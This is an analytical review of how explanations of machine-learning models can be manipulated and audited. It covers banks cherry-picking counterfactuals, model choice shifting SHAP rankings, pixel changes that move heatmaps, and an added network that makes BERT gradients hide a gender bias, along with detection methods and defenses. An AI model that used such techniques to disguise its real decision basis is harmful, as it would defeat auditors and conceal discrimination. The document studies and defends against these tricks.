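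If the bank's criterion is the fewest changed features, the best explanation shows that gender matters, and reporting either of the others is cherry-picking. If the criterion is distance, the explanation with a permanent job and an income of €26,000 is best by a margin of 0.019. Both criteria are standard, so a bank that looks at the candidates before announcing its criterion can hide the role of gender and still appear to have followed its own rule.

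### How much an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues then tested three levels of access on the Adult census dataset, using a random forest that predicts income. The simulated provider withheld counterfactuals that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

An auditor with **full access** has the model, the code, the random seeds (the numbers that fix any random steps) and the stated criterion, and can regenerate every candidate explanation. The provider had run DiCE with ten seeds. When the provider claimed to report the nearest counterfactual, the auditor found better candidates among the first ten people. The auditor found none among those ten when the stated criterion was changing the fewest features, because the reported explanations tied with the best ones. Under that criterion, a better candidate existed for eight of the first 100 people. At that rate, an auditor checking ten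 random cases would miss the cherry-picking about 43% of the time, and would need about 36 cases for a 95% chance of catching it.

With **partial access**, the auditor lacks something, such as the seeds or the model, and can't regenerate the exact candidates. Cherry-picked explanations are often not noticeably worse, so the auditor can't rely on their quality to detect them. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, with each run averaged over 500 people. In each pair, one run could change any feature, while the other could not change the sensitive ones. The restricted run changed fewer features on average in 25 pairs, and so looked better. DiCE stops at the first change that works, so its results depend heavily on chance.

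With **explanations only**, detection is practically impossible, because a provider free to use any model and any method could have produced any explanation. There is a narrow exception when the explanations contradict what the provider says about its model. Suppose a bank says it uses a linear model, but tells some men to earn more than €50,000 and some women to earn less. In a linear model, income affects everyone's result in the same direction, so applicants who pooled their explanations could show that the bank's description was false.

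Even with full access, an auditor who reproduces a reported explanation knows only that the stated procedure could have produced it, not whether the provider tried other procedures and discarded the results. Hinns and colleagues therefore want methods, seeds and criteria fixed in advance, preferably through standards for each industry. This seems right, because an auditor can check a rule that existed before the results much more easily than a motive. An auditor who can query the model can also test for discrimination more directly by changing only the applicant's sex and seeing whether the decision changes.

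### Choosing among accurate models

A provider who must follow a fixed explanation procedure can still choose the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* studies models that make matching predictions. Its main experiment uses four tree-based models and one logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. It keeps the cases where all five models predict the same class and compares how SHAP ranks the features for each pair of models, for a total of 93,510 comparisons.

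The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models, but 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

Interactions explain why model type should matter. For a linear model with weights w, the SHAP value of feature j is

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$$

so no other feature's value can affect it. A tree-based model can learn a product such as x₁x₂, and the score of x₁ then depends on x₂ as well. More data won't remove this difference if the real relationship contains interactions.

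With the census data, a provider could choose the model whose explanation looks better. For people whose income both models predicted identically, according to SHAP, XGBoost (a tree-based model) relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression relied mainly on education, sex and age. A company worried about a fairness audit would prefer the first list, which omits sex. But XGBoost could still infer sex from the "relationship" feature, because its values include "husband" and "wife".

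However, the study's title overstates the result. Neural networks disagreed substantially with each other in 34.4% of comparisons, although they belong to the same class. The main experiment also used one algorithm to calculate SHAP values for the trees and another for the logistic regression, which may explain part of the gap. When the study used LIME for all the models on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. The study attributes this to LIME's linear approximations, but the change of algorithm could also have contributed.

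In a further experiment with models trained on identical data, the correlation was 1.000 between XGBoost models with different random seeds and 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. The first result is weak evidence about tree-based models in general, because XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling and changing the seed probably produced the same model.

The models also differed slightly in accuracy. The logistic regressions averaged 79.2%, and the tree-based models between 81.8% and 82.7%. Still, the results support the more modest claim that a provider can change the stated reasons for a decision by changing the model.

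### Judging an explanation without a correct answer

An examiner who receives an attribution could try to test it directly. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose a method called AXE for this purpose. The idea is that if an explanation names the features that matter, those features should be enough to predict what the model does. For each input, the examiner takes these steps:

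1. Take the n features with the largest scores in the explanation, ignoring signs.
2. Delete all the other features from the dataset.
3. Find the k inputs in the dataset that are most similar on the remaining features.
4. Predict the model's output for the original input from its outputs for those neighbors.
5. Check whether this prediction matches the model's actual output.

The AXE score is the share of inputs in the dataset for which the prediction matches the model's output. Suppose the data form four clusters, centered at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model outputs 1 whenever x₁ is positive. For the input (2, 2), if the explanation identifies x₁ as the important feature, the nearest neighbors come from the two clusters on the right, where the model always outputs 1, and the prediction is correct. If the explanation identifies x₂ instead, the neighbors come from the two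 upper clusters. The model outputs 1 in one and 0 in the other, so the prediction is no better than chance.

AXE needs only real data and the model's outputs on that data. It never queries the model on off-data inputs, which is an advantage because a manipulator can make a model behave differently on such inputs.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, report that AXE detects misleading explanations with a 100% success rate. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well.) The figure comes from ten models, on three datasets about credit and crime, that had been altered so that LIME or SHAP would point to a harmless feature. On real data, each model decided by race or gender alone. Rawal and colleagues wrote simple explanations by hand, each naming one feature as important, instead of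 scoring the explanations that LIME and SHAP produced. They then checked whether AXE scored the correct feature above the harmless one.

It did so for all ten models. The correct explanations scored between 0.955 and 1.000, and the misleading ones between 0.680 and 0.765. Two older measures, which alter features and record how much the output changes, failed on three and seven models, respectively.

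The result is good, but the test was easy because the model used a single feature, which predicts the model's output almost perfectly. Most real models use more than one. The test also gave AXE the correct explanation to compare with the false one. An examiner who has only the false explanation would see a score of perhaps 0.75 and have to decide whether that is low. With the dataset and the model's outputs, the examiner could score every feature and notice that race scores much higher than the feature in the report.

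Correlated features are a more basic problem. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, AXE gives both the same score even if the model ignores x₂. Like a probe, it measures whether a feature is predictive, not whether the model uses it. A provider whose model uses race could therefore name a close substitute in the explanation and still receive a high score.

### Detecting altered explanations

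Some providers may go further and change the explanation itself. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, studied this with neural networks that classify movie reviews and scientific abstracts. They generated honest explanations with GradCAM, a gradient method that highlights the words supporting a classification, and created deceptive ones by removing certain words or distorting the scores. They also tested false classifications paired with matching explanations.

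The researchers first trained a detector on examples labeled as honest or deceptive. Its accuracy rarely exceeded 60% when the deception was slight, compared with 50% for guessing, but exceeded 90% when the deception was strong. The paper's summary figure is over 80% for "seemingly minor" deception, given enough knowledge of the subject.

Schneider and colleagues' other approach needs no labeled examples. The examiner trains stand-in models on the provider's reported decisions, runs GradCAM on each one, and checks whether the provider's explanations differ from the stand-ins' by more than the stand-ins' explanations differ from each other. They trained 35 stand-ins and could again detect strong deception but not slight deception. Detection became harder when the stand-ins had more varied designs, because honest explanations then varied more.

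Both approaches depend on a **reference explanation**, a method that the examiner trusts and that the provider claims to have used. If the provider honestly used LIME and the examiner expected GradCAM, ordinary disagreement between the methods could look like deception. The stand-ins also need to resemble the hidden model. If the provider uses a tree-based model and the examiner builds linear stand-ins, honest explanations may well look suspicious.

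People did badly without such tools. Schneider and colleagues showed 140 participants true and false classifications of movie reviews, each with a supporting explanation. Participants rated how much they agreed that each classification was correct on a five-point scale, and the average was 3.74 for the true ones and 3.58 for the false ones. More recently, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argued from another user study that people too readily trust explanations that follow the field's recommendations for good design.

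Schneider and colleagues also prove that a provider who lies consistently, such as by always swapping the labels "cat" and "dog", can't be caught by anyone who doesn't know what cats and dogs are. But they show that an auditor can prove the explanations leave out a feature the model uses if two inputs differ only in that feature and the model decides them differently. This supports the test of changing only the applicant's sex. They recommend that regulators give auditors access to the model.

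### Why a single clean explanation proves little

Suppose, hypothetically, that 10% of banks use models that discriminate by sex, and that a randomly chosen explanation from such a model mentions sex 40% of the time. Explanations from the other banks never mention it. If an examiner draws ten explanations at random from one bank, for ten unrelated applicants, and none mentions sex, the probability that the bank discriminates falls from 10% to

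$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6^{10}}{0.1 \times 0.6^{10} + 0.9} \approx 0.07\%$$

If the bank chooses the explanations and can always find one that omits sex, a discriminating bank and an honest bank will send equally clean reports. The probability stays at 10%, however many reports the examiner reads. The bank may have conflicting explanations on its computers, but an examiner who sees only the chosen one for each decision cannot observe any disagreement.

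## Altered images and averaged heatmaps

Someone who submits an image can alter its pixels first, even if they can't choose the explanation method or replace the model. A suitable change makes the heatmap (a picture of each pixel's attribution) highlight something else, while the image looks the same and gets the same prediction. The examiner still has the unaltered model, so comparing explanation methods should work better here than against a bank that provides only one explanation of its choosing.

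### Moving the heatmap but not the prediction

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered 512 ImageNet photographs to change the heatmaps produced by the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. They changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. Every photograph kept its label and the model's confidence hardly changed, but the heatmaps changed greatly. In a photograph of a truck, the highlighted area moved from the truck to a cloud above it. Such a shift could do harm if a doctor used a heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy. Heatmaps from integrated gradients were the hardest to alter.

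Random noise of the same size also changed which pixels scored highest. On average, fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000, although this is well above the 2% that two random selections from a photograph of about 50,000 pixels would share. The noise left the overall shape of the heatmap roughly intact, whereas the deliberate changes moved it. An examiner therefore has little reason to suspect tampering when two nearly identical images have different top pixels, but a shift in the overall shape is more suspicious.

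Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the false heatmap in advance. They altered a picture of a dog so that its heatmap matched that of a cat picture, and made another heatmap spell out a message saying it had been manipulated. This worked for all six methods they tried, on 100 images each, without changing any image's classification. One of the six was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with a fixed amount of relevance at the output and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each unit.

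Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient is correct at both the original image and the altered one. The network's gradient does change abruptly between the two.

### Sharp bends in the output

Many image classifiers consist largely of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. The graph of a ReLU unit is two straight lines that meet at a corner, so the graph of the whole network's output is made of flat pieces that meet at sharp bends. Crossing a bend can change the slope completely while hardly changing the output.

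One ReLU unit is enough to show this:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

Suppose a manipulator changes the input from (1.01, 1.00) to (1.00, 1.01). The output is 1.01 both times. Here are the scores for x₁ and x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) where the method needs one:

| Method | Original input | Altered input |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.01, 0 | 0, 1.01 |
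| Occlusion | 0.01, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| SHAP | 0.51, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |

The gradient and integrated gradients move all the credit from one feature to the other. SHAP's scores barely change, because SHAP also evaluates the model with one feature missing, and the remaining feature can almost fully replace it. The gradient and SHAP disagree as strongly on the original input as on the altered one, so comparing them doesn't reveal the alteration. The gradient's instability is a better clue, and an examiner can detect it with a single method by trying slightly different inputs.

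Dombrowski and colleagues turned this intuition into a bound. All the images that give the network the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to that surface. If the surface curves sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way. Let h be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let p and p₀ be two nearby images with the same output. Then

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\; d(p, p_0)$$

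where d is the distance between the images along the surface, λ_max is the sharpest curvature nearby, and C depends on the network's weights. β comes from softplus, a rounded version of ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

The curve is gentle when β is small and approaches ReLU's corner as β grows. A ReLU network corresponds to an infinite β, so the bound no longer limits anything. The theorem covers only the gradient method, though methods such as LRP appear to behave similarly in the experiments.

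The number of pixels matters too. Ghorbani and colleagues approximate the change in the gradient as Hδ, where δ is the change to the image and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the gradient changes with each pixel. In an image with many pixels, tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the gradient. This fits their finding that small CIFAR-10 images were harder to manipulate than ImageNet photographs.

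The bound also suggests a remedy. Dombrowski and colleagues computed the heatmap on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU, and the original heatmap reappeared as they lowered β. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network, because it uses many noisy copies of the image. New manipulations aimed directly at the smoothed methods worked much less well than manipulations of the unsmoothed ones.

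One objection to the softplus version is that the examiner explains a different network from the one that made the prediction. In the two-feature example, smoothing with β = 1 gives both features a score of about 0.50 on both inputs. These scores are stable, but they aren't the real model's slope at either point. They describe the model's typical behavior nearby, which may be what an auditor wants to know.

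### From one heatmap method to another

Smoothing repairs a single method, whereas Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, tested whether using several methods would protect the examiner. They used 100 images and VGG16, a widely used image classifier. Their manipulator knew the network's design and weights and could change the image freely, but couldn't alter the network.

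In Rieger and Hansen's first scenario, the manipulator doesn't know which method the examiner will use. They altered images to give guided backpropagation a false heatmap, then ran LRP on the same images. For most images, the LRP heatmap resembled the false target much less than the guided backpropagation heatmap did. They repeated this with other pairs of methods and concluded that such changes transfer poorly between methods, in line with earlier work by Zhang and colleagues. They present the results as scatter plots and don't give an average rate of transfer.

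Noppel reaches a similar conclusion in a review of later research. Manipulations usually fail to transfer to another method unless the manipulator designs them to, but there is some transfer between methods in the same family. In Noppel's own experiments, which altered the model instead of the image, manipulations transferred substantially between two GradCAM-type methods.

Guided backpropagation and LRP also belong to the same broad family, since both pass signals backwards through the network, but manipulations transferred poorly between them. The similarity of two calculations probably matters more than whether they share a family label. Similar methods, such as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, tend to agree on ordinary inputs, so a conflict between them would be meaningful, but a single manipulation is more likely to distort both. Less similar methods are harder to distort together,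 but they often disagree when nobody has tampered with anything.

### Attacking the average

The second scenario is harder for the examiner. Rieger and Hansen scaled the heatmaps from the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and LRP so that each had the same total relevance, then averaged them pixel by pixel. Their manipulator knew exactly how they computed this average and targeted it directly. For comparison, they also attacked each of the three methods separately, as well as integrated gradients, which they had left out of the average because it takes about thirty times as long to compute.

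Two heatmaps from the same method often look somewhat alike even when the images are unrelated. Rieger and Hansen therefore measured how much the attack increased each heatmap's similarity to the false target. A score of 0 means the attack had no effect.

In a separate test, the manipulator tried to remove all relevance from a central square of the heatmap that covered a quarter of the image. Before the attack, this square held 34% to 41% of the total relevance, depending on the method. The last column gives the share of that relevance left after the attack.

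| Attacked heatmap | Rise in correlation with false target | Rise in overlap of top 10% of pixels | Average squared change to the image | Relevance left in the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 | 6% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 | 2% |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 | 1% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 | 4% |
| Average of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 | 14% |

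Averaging helped, making the rise in correlation about a quarter to a third smaller than for the single methods, with standard errors of only about 0.01. Rieger and Hansen suggest that averaging different methods smooths the heatmap, much as SmoothGrad does. They also show that the average heatmap's squared error can't exceed the typical error of the methods in it.

But the average was still vulnerable. A rise of 0.54 is a large shift toward a picture that the manipulator chose, and in the square test the manipulator removed 86% of the relevance. When measured by the squared distance between heatmaps, the average did hardly any better than the plain gradient, although Rieger and Hansen note that this measure matches visible changes poorly.

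The attack on the average also altered the images least, by about half as much as the attack on the plain gradient and an eighth as much as the attack on guided backpropagation. Rieger and Hansen take this as further evidence that averaging removes weak points. It could also mean that the attack on the average could have altered the images more. Allowing the same amount of change in every attack would show how much of the average's advantage remains.

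A stable heatmap can still be unfaithful. Guided backpropagation makes up a third of this average, although its heatmaps hardly depend on what the network learned. In an earlier paper, *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019), Rieger and Hansen did test quality, by removing the image regions with the highest scores and measuring how quickly the prediction collapsed. Averages did at least as well as each individual method on all five networks. However, those averages combined five methods, including GradCAM and SmoothGrad but not LRP, so the result doesn't directly apply to the average they later attacked.

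### Averaging is not an alarm

These experiments provide limited evidence about disagreement between families of methods, because the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, LRP and integrated gradients all send signals backwards through the network. Rieger and Hansen included LIME, a perturbation method, only in the quality tests, so they didn't check whether a change aimed at a gradient method also misleads a method that removes parts of the image.

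Averaging also discards the disagreement between methods. If two heatmaps highlight a dog and a third highlights the background, the average shows a bright dog and a fainter background, and the examiner can't tell from it that the methods disagreed. An alarm would have to measure the disagreement and compare it with the usual level on unaltered images. Rieger and Hansen had suitable images for this but did not report how far the heatmaps diverged after an attack or how often ordinary images would have set off an alarm.

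They came closest with a variant in their earlier paper that divides each pixel's average score by the spread of the methods' scores:

$$E = \frac{\bar{E}}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here Ē is the average score, σ is the standard deviation across methods, and ε is a constant that prevents division by a number near zero. Pixels on which the methods disagree lose relevance. Rieger and Hansen didn't test this variant against manipulation, because attacking it would have been awkward to compute.

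The poor transfer in the first scenario suggests that an alarm based on disagreement could catch a manipulator who targets one method and doesn't expect a second. It would be less reliable against someone who knows which methods the examiner compares. That person could try to produce the same false explanation in all of them, and the methods would agree to the extent that this worked.

Noppel also suggests testing the quality of the suspicious heatmap. If the highest-scoring pixels matter, deleting them should change the prediction. This in effect uses a perturbation method to check a gradient method. But researchers designed these tests to grade explanation methods over many images, and whether they can detect a single altered image is an open question. In the example with two features, the gradient would fail this check even on the original input, because deleting the feature with all the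 credit lowers the output by only 0.01.

### Running the same method on a second network

The examiner can also keep the method fixed and change the network. Noppel altered CIFAR-10 images so that GradCAM would highlight a square, and measured the average squared distance between each heatmap and that square. On the attacked network, the distance fell from 0.286 to 0.056 while prediction accuracy stayed about the same. On two other networks of the same design, the average distance for the same images was 0.273, so the false heatmap had almost disappeared.

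Noppel presents this as a limit on what the attacker can do, but it could also help an examiner. If an image's heatmap looks strange on the network in use but normal on similar networks, the image is more likely to have been tampered with. The examiner would first need to know how much the networks' heatmaps differ on ordinary images, because even unmanipulated networks can reach the same prediction in different ways. An attacker with access to all the networks might also be able to target them together.

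In a related experiment, Noppel left one quarter of each image untouched and tried to forge the whole heatmap. The forgery was least accurate in the untouched quarter, where the squared distance for GradCAM was 0.137, compared with about 0.10 elsewhere. An attacker who can alter only part of an image therefore has less control over the heatmap in the rest of it.

### Adversarial training

The developer of a network, unlike the examiner, can make the network itself less fragile. In ordinary adversarial training, the developer repeatedly alters training images so that the network misclassifies them, then trains it to classify the altered images correctly, without taking explanations into account.

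Noppel tested three versions of ordinary adversarial training against attacks on GradCAM, using CIFAR-10 and a small network called ResNet20. Seven people judged whether sample heatmaps were close to the square the attack was meant to produce, and Noppel chose the threshold for a successful attack that best matched their judgments. Attacks that preserved the prediction succeeded on practically every image without a defense, and on 0% after any of the three versions of training.

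A low attack success rate could be misleading, because a network that gave the same heatmap for every image would resist every attack, even though its heatmaps would be useless as explanations. Noppel therefore also compared the defended networks' heatmaps on unaltered images with those of the original networks. The average squared distance between them was at most 0.047, so the explanations were largely unchanged.

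Training specifically against attacks on explanations often worked worse, although it took about six times as long. Noppel tested four such methods. When attacks preserved the prediction, they still succeeded at least 98% of the time against two of the methods, even when training had included that type of attack. Only one of the four worked well. Two defenses that earlier researchers designed to stabilize explanations also failed. Noppel writes in the thesis's closing summary that explanation-aware training cut the success rate to about 0%, but this holds mainly for attacks that also change the prediction. The failures may partly reflect the choice of settings, since Noppel's search for good ones had unsatisfactory results for attacks that preserve the prediction.

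Noppel leaves open why ordinary adversarial training works so well. Training a network to keep its predictions steady under small changes may also make its output curve more gently, which would fit the bound that Dombrowski and colleagues derived. Both ordinary and explanation-aware adversarial training make the network less accurate on ordinary images. The undefended networks classified about 92% of them correctly. Networks with explanation-aware training often stayed above 80%, and those with ordinary adversarial training did worse.

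The result also covers only GradCAM and images of 32 by 32 pixels. GradCAM computes its coarse heatmaps from a late layer of the network, so its stability may not carry over to methods that score every pixel. Larger images may be harder to protect, since Ghorbani and colleagues found them easier to manipulate.

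## A text classifier with misleading gradients

An altered image misleads the examiner about one prediction, but a developer who controls the model can build a classifier whose gradients mislead on almost every input. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT-based classifiers in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*. Their work is the clearest case in which a second method exposes the tampering.

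The researchers added a smaller network to each finished classifier and summed the two outputs. The added network gives every answer nearly the same score, so it rarely changes which answer scores highest, but its gradients are very large for certain words. In one version, these are the first word of each text, and in another they are stop words (common words such as "the" and "of").

The modified model made the same prediction as the original on 99% of movie-review sentences and 98% of language-inference examples, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the reviews was 92.7% before the change and 92.8% with the first-word version. The main exception was the stop-word version of a question-answering model, where the share of exactly correct answers fell from 77.0% to 73.4%, a drop that a routine performance test might catch.

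### Which word comes out on top

Wang and colleagues then ran three gradient methods. The one they call "gradient" multiplies each word's slope by the numbers that represent the word, so it is a form of gradient × input. The table gives the share of texts in which each method ranked the first word highest, before and after the first-word version.

| Task | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
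|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8.3% → 99.5% | 7.9% → 98.3% | 2.2% → 2.8% |
| Language inference | 0.6% → 98.3% | 1.1% → 97.1% | 0.3% → 2.5% |
| Question answering | 0.5% → 49.0% | 0.4% → 62.7% | 5.6% → 5.6% |
| Surgeon or physician, from a biography | 5.8% → 97.4% | 6.4% → 87.9% | 1.0% → 2.9% |

The stop-word version worked similarly. On sentiment classification, the gradient ranked a stop word highest in 97.2% of sentences, up from 13.9%, while integrated gradients stayed at 10.0%.

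The sentiment figures imply that the gradient and integrated gradients chose different top words in at least 96.7% of sentences. That alone wouldn't prove tampering, because methods often disagree about ordinary transformers. It is more suspicious that the gradient chose the first word of nearly every sentence, since a sentiment classifier has no good reason to rely on that word. An examiner could notice this from the gradient alone, but wouldn't know whether the model really relied on first words or the gradient was misleading. Integrated gradients suggests that the gradient was misleading, and deleting the first word from a few sentences would test this directly.

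HotFlip, one of the gradient-based tools that Wang and colleagues tested, already partly performs this check. It replaces the words with the steepest gradients, one at a time, until the prediction changes. For the original sentiment model, one replacement was enough in 31.7% of cases. For the first-word version, a similar share (31.4%) needed two, because HotFlip typically replaced the first word first. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure of HotFlip, but an examiner following the replacements would see that changing the supposedly most important word did not change the prediction.

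Input reduction gives no such clue. It removes the lowest-scoring words as long as the prediction stays the same, and treats the remaining words as the important ones. With the stop-word version, only stop words remained in 28.3% of sentiment examples, up from 4.8%.

### Hiding gender bias

The surgeon-or-physician classifier shows why a developer might want to do this. Wang and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data so the classifier would learn to rely on gender. They then compared the average score of gender pronouns with the average score of all words.

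| Method | Original classifier | With the stop-word network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 15% above average | 56% below average |
| SmoothGrad | 17% above average | 51% below average |
| Integrated gradients | 43% above average | 54% above average |

An auditor who used only the gradient would conclude that gender hardly mattered. SmoothGrad would seem to confirm this, because the same alteration distorted the results of both methods. Integrated gradients would contradict those results, and the auditor could then find out whether gender mattered by swapping "she" for "he" and checking whether the predicted profession changes.

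### A stronger version

Wang and colleagues also tried reducing the classifier's own gradients before adding the second network. Integrated gradients then ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of movie-review sentences, but in only 5.6% of language-inference examples. The stop-word version gave similar results, 46.7% and 6.2%.

Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference between the tasks. The difference in scale between the two networks probably plays a part. When they ran integrated gradients on the added network by itself, the first word always ranked highest. In the combined model, the added network's contributions are much smaller than the classifier's, so shrinking the classifier's slopes may give the added network a larger share. But the extra training may also have changed which words the classifier relies on. Running integrated gradients on the retrained classifier alone would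 help separate these explanations, but they don't report doing so.

Counting top-ranked words can also miss a partial shift in scores. In a repeat of the experiment with an LSTM, the share of sentences in which integrated gradients ranked the first word highest fell from 6.1% to 3.8%, but the first word's average share of the total score rose from 5.2% to 18.1%.

### Steep slopes and tiny changes

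A network can have steep slopes and an almost constant output if the slopes keep changing direction. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, illustrate this with a low, rapid sine wave. Here is one such wave and its slope:

$$g(x) = 0.01\sin(10000x) \qquad\qquad g'(x) = 100\cos(10000x)$$

The output always stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but its slope reaches 100. The wave rises and falls nearly 1,600 times between x = 0 and x = 1.

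Suppose an honest model simply outputs x₂, and its developer adds g(x₁). At the input (1, 1), the output changes from 1 to 0.997. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the methods give these scores:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −95.2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, exact | −0.003 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | −12.6 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, 300 steps | −0.36 | 1 |
| Occlusion | −0.003 | 1 |

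The gradient gives the correct slope, but the slope only predicts the effect of changes in x₁ too small for the wave to reverse direction. Exact integrated gradients adds up all the rises and falls along the path, which almost cancel. Occlusion compares only the outputs with and without x₁. Both methods return the wave's actual effect on the output, −0.003.

How well SmoothGrad works here depends on how wide its noise is compared with the waves. If the noise spans many waves, the positive and negative slopes cancel on average, but with only ten noisy copies the result would still typically be off by about 22. If the noise is much narrower than one wave, the slopes hardly cancel. Either problem could explain why SmoothGrad did so badly on the altered BERT models.

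### Integrated gradients with too few steps

A computer usually approximates the integral in integrated gradients by averaging slopes at m points along the path:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

The approximation fails if the slope changes a lot between neighboring points. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate error bound that grows with how quickly the slope changes and with the square of the distance between points. In the example, the slope swings from 100 to −100 over a distance of about 0.0003, but 300 steps sample it only every 0.0033. The sampled slopes don't fully cancel, so some of the misleading gradient remains in the score. Even with 10,000 steps, the score is −0.013 instead of −0.003.

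Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, advise checking the scores by adding them up and comparing the total with the model's change in output from the baseline, then using more steps if the two don't roughly match. In the example, the scores from 10 steps add up to −11.6, while the output changed by 0.997.

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that this gap equals the numerical error in the total. The total can still be right when individual scores are wrong, since an error of +12 on one word cancels an error of −12 on another. Adding steps until each score stops changing too is therefore safer.

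The number of steps needed depends on the model. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 were usually enough, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which scores paths through an ordinary image model, the scores added up to within 1% of the output change even at the smallest number of steps, and the error was negligible at 64. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of language models, used 512 points for most of its baselines and 2,048 for the rest.

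Wang and colleagues used only 10 steps. They report that changing the number of steps made little difference, which is evidence that numerical error isn't the main cause of the 47.8% in the stronger version. They don't report the sum check, which would have been better evidence.

Another solution is to calculate each step's contribution from the actual change in output across it, as *IG-Lens* (2026) does when scoring the layers of a language model. The total is then correct for any number of steps, and a steep slope adds nothing if the output doesn't change.

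### What implementation invariance protects

Wang and colleagues attribute the resilience of integrated gradients to implementation invariance, the property that models computing the same function receive the same scores. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with two small networks:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

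These two networks always give the same output, because both return 0 whenever x₁ is below 1 and their inner expressions are identical otherwise. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients returns 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT returns 1.5 and −0.5 for the first but 2 and −1 for the second, because it passes contributions back through the internal units, which differ between the two networks.

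The property protects only methods whose scores depend entirely on how outputs respond to inputs, so a developer could still change the results of DeepLIFT, LRP or activation patching by rearranging the model's internals.

Implementation invariance can't explain why integrated gradients did better than the other two methods. Plain gradients have the property too, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad among the methods that satisfy it. The property also applies only when two models are exactly equivalent, and the altered BERT classifiers were only nearly equivalent to the originals. The difference here depends on how much an attribution can change when the output changes slightly.

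Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, answer this for methods that remove features. For occlusion and SHAP, if f and f′ are two models and d is the number of features, then

$$\|\phi(f,x) - \phi(f',x)\|_2 \;\le\; 2\sqrt{d}\;\max_z |f(z) - f'(z)|$$

The left side is the distance between the two lists of scores. If the outputs for a 25-word text never differ by more than 0.01, this distance can't exceed 0.1, however steep the slopes are. The gradient has no such bound, as the sine wave shows.

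It doesn't hold for integrated gradients either. Completeness fixes only the total, so large scores on different features can cancel. Suppose the developer adds a wave that depends on the difference between the two features:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + 0.01\sin\big(10000(x_1 - x_2)\big)$$

On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two features are always equal, so the wave stays at zero, but its slope is 100 in x₁ and −100 in x₂ at every point. The gradient and exact integrated gradients therefore both return 100 for x₁ and −99 for x₂. These values pass the sum check, and adding integration steps doesn't change them. Occlusion and SHAP both return −0.003 for x₁ and 1.003 for x₂. The success of integrated gradients on the BERT models was shown experimentally for only one kind of alteration, so an examiner has good reason to add a perturbation method.

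Wang and colleagues expected that their alteration wouldn't affect LIME and SHAP, but they didn't run either method. The bound supports this expectation only if the added network's output also stays small on the incomplete texts these methods create, and the matching predictions on real sentences don't show that it does. Lin and colleagues note that the bound's maximum must be taken over every possible input for occlusion and for single-baseline or interventional SHAP, but only over realistic inputs for conditional SHAP.

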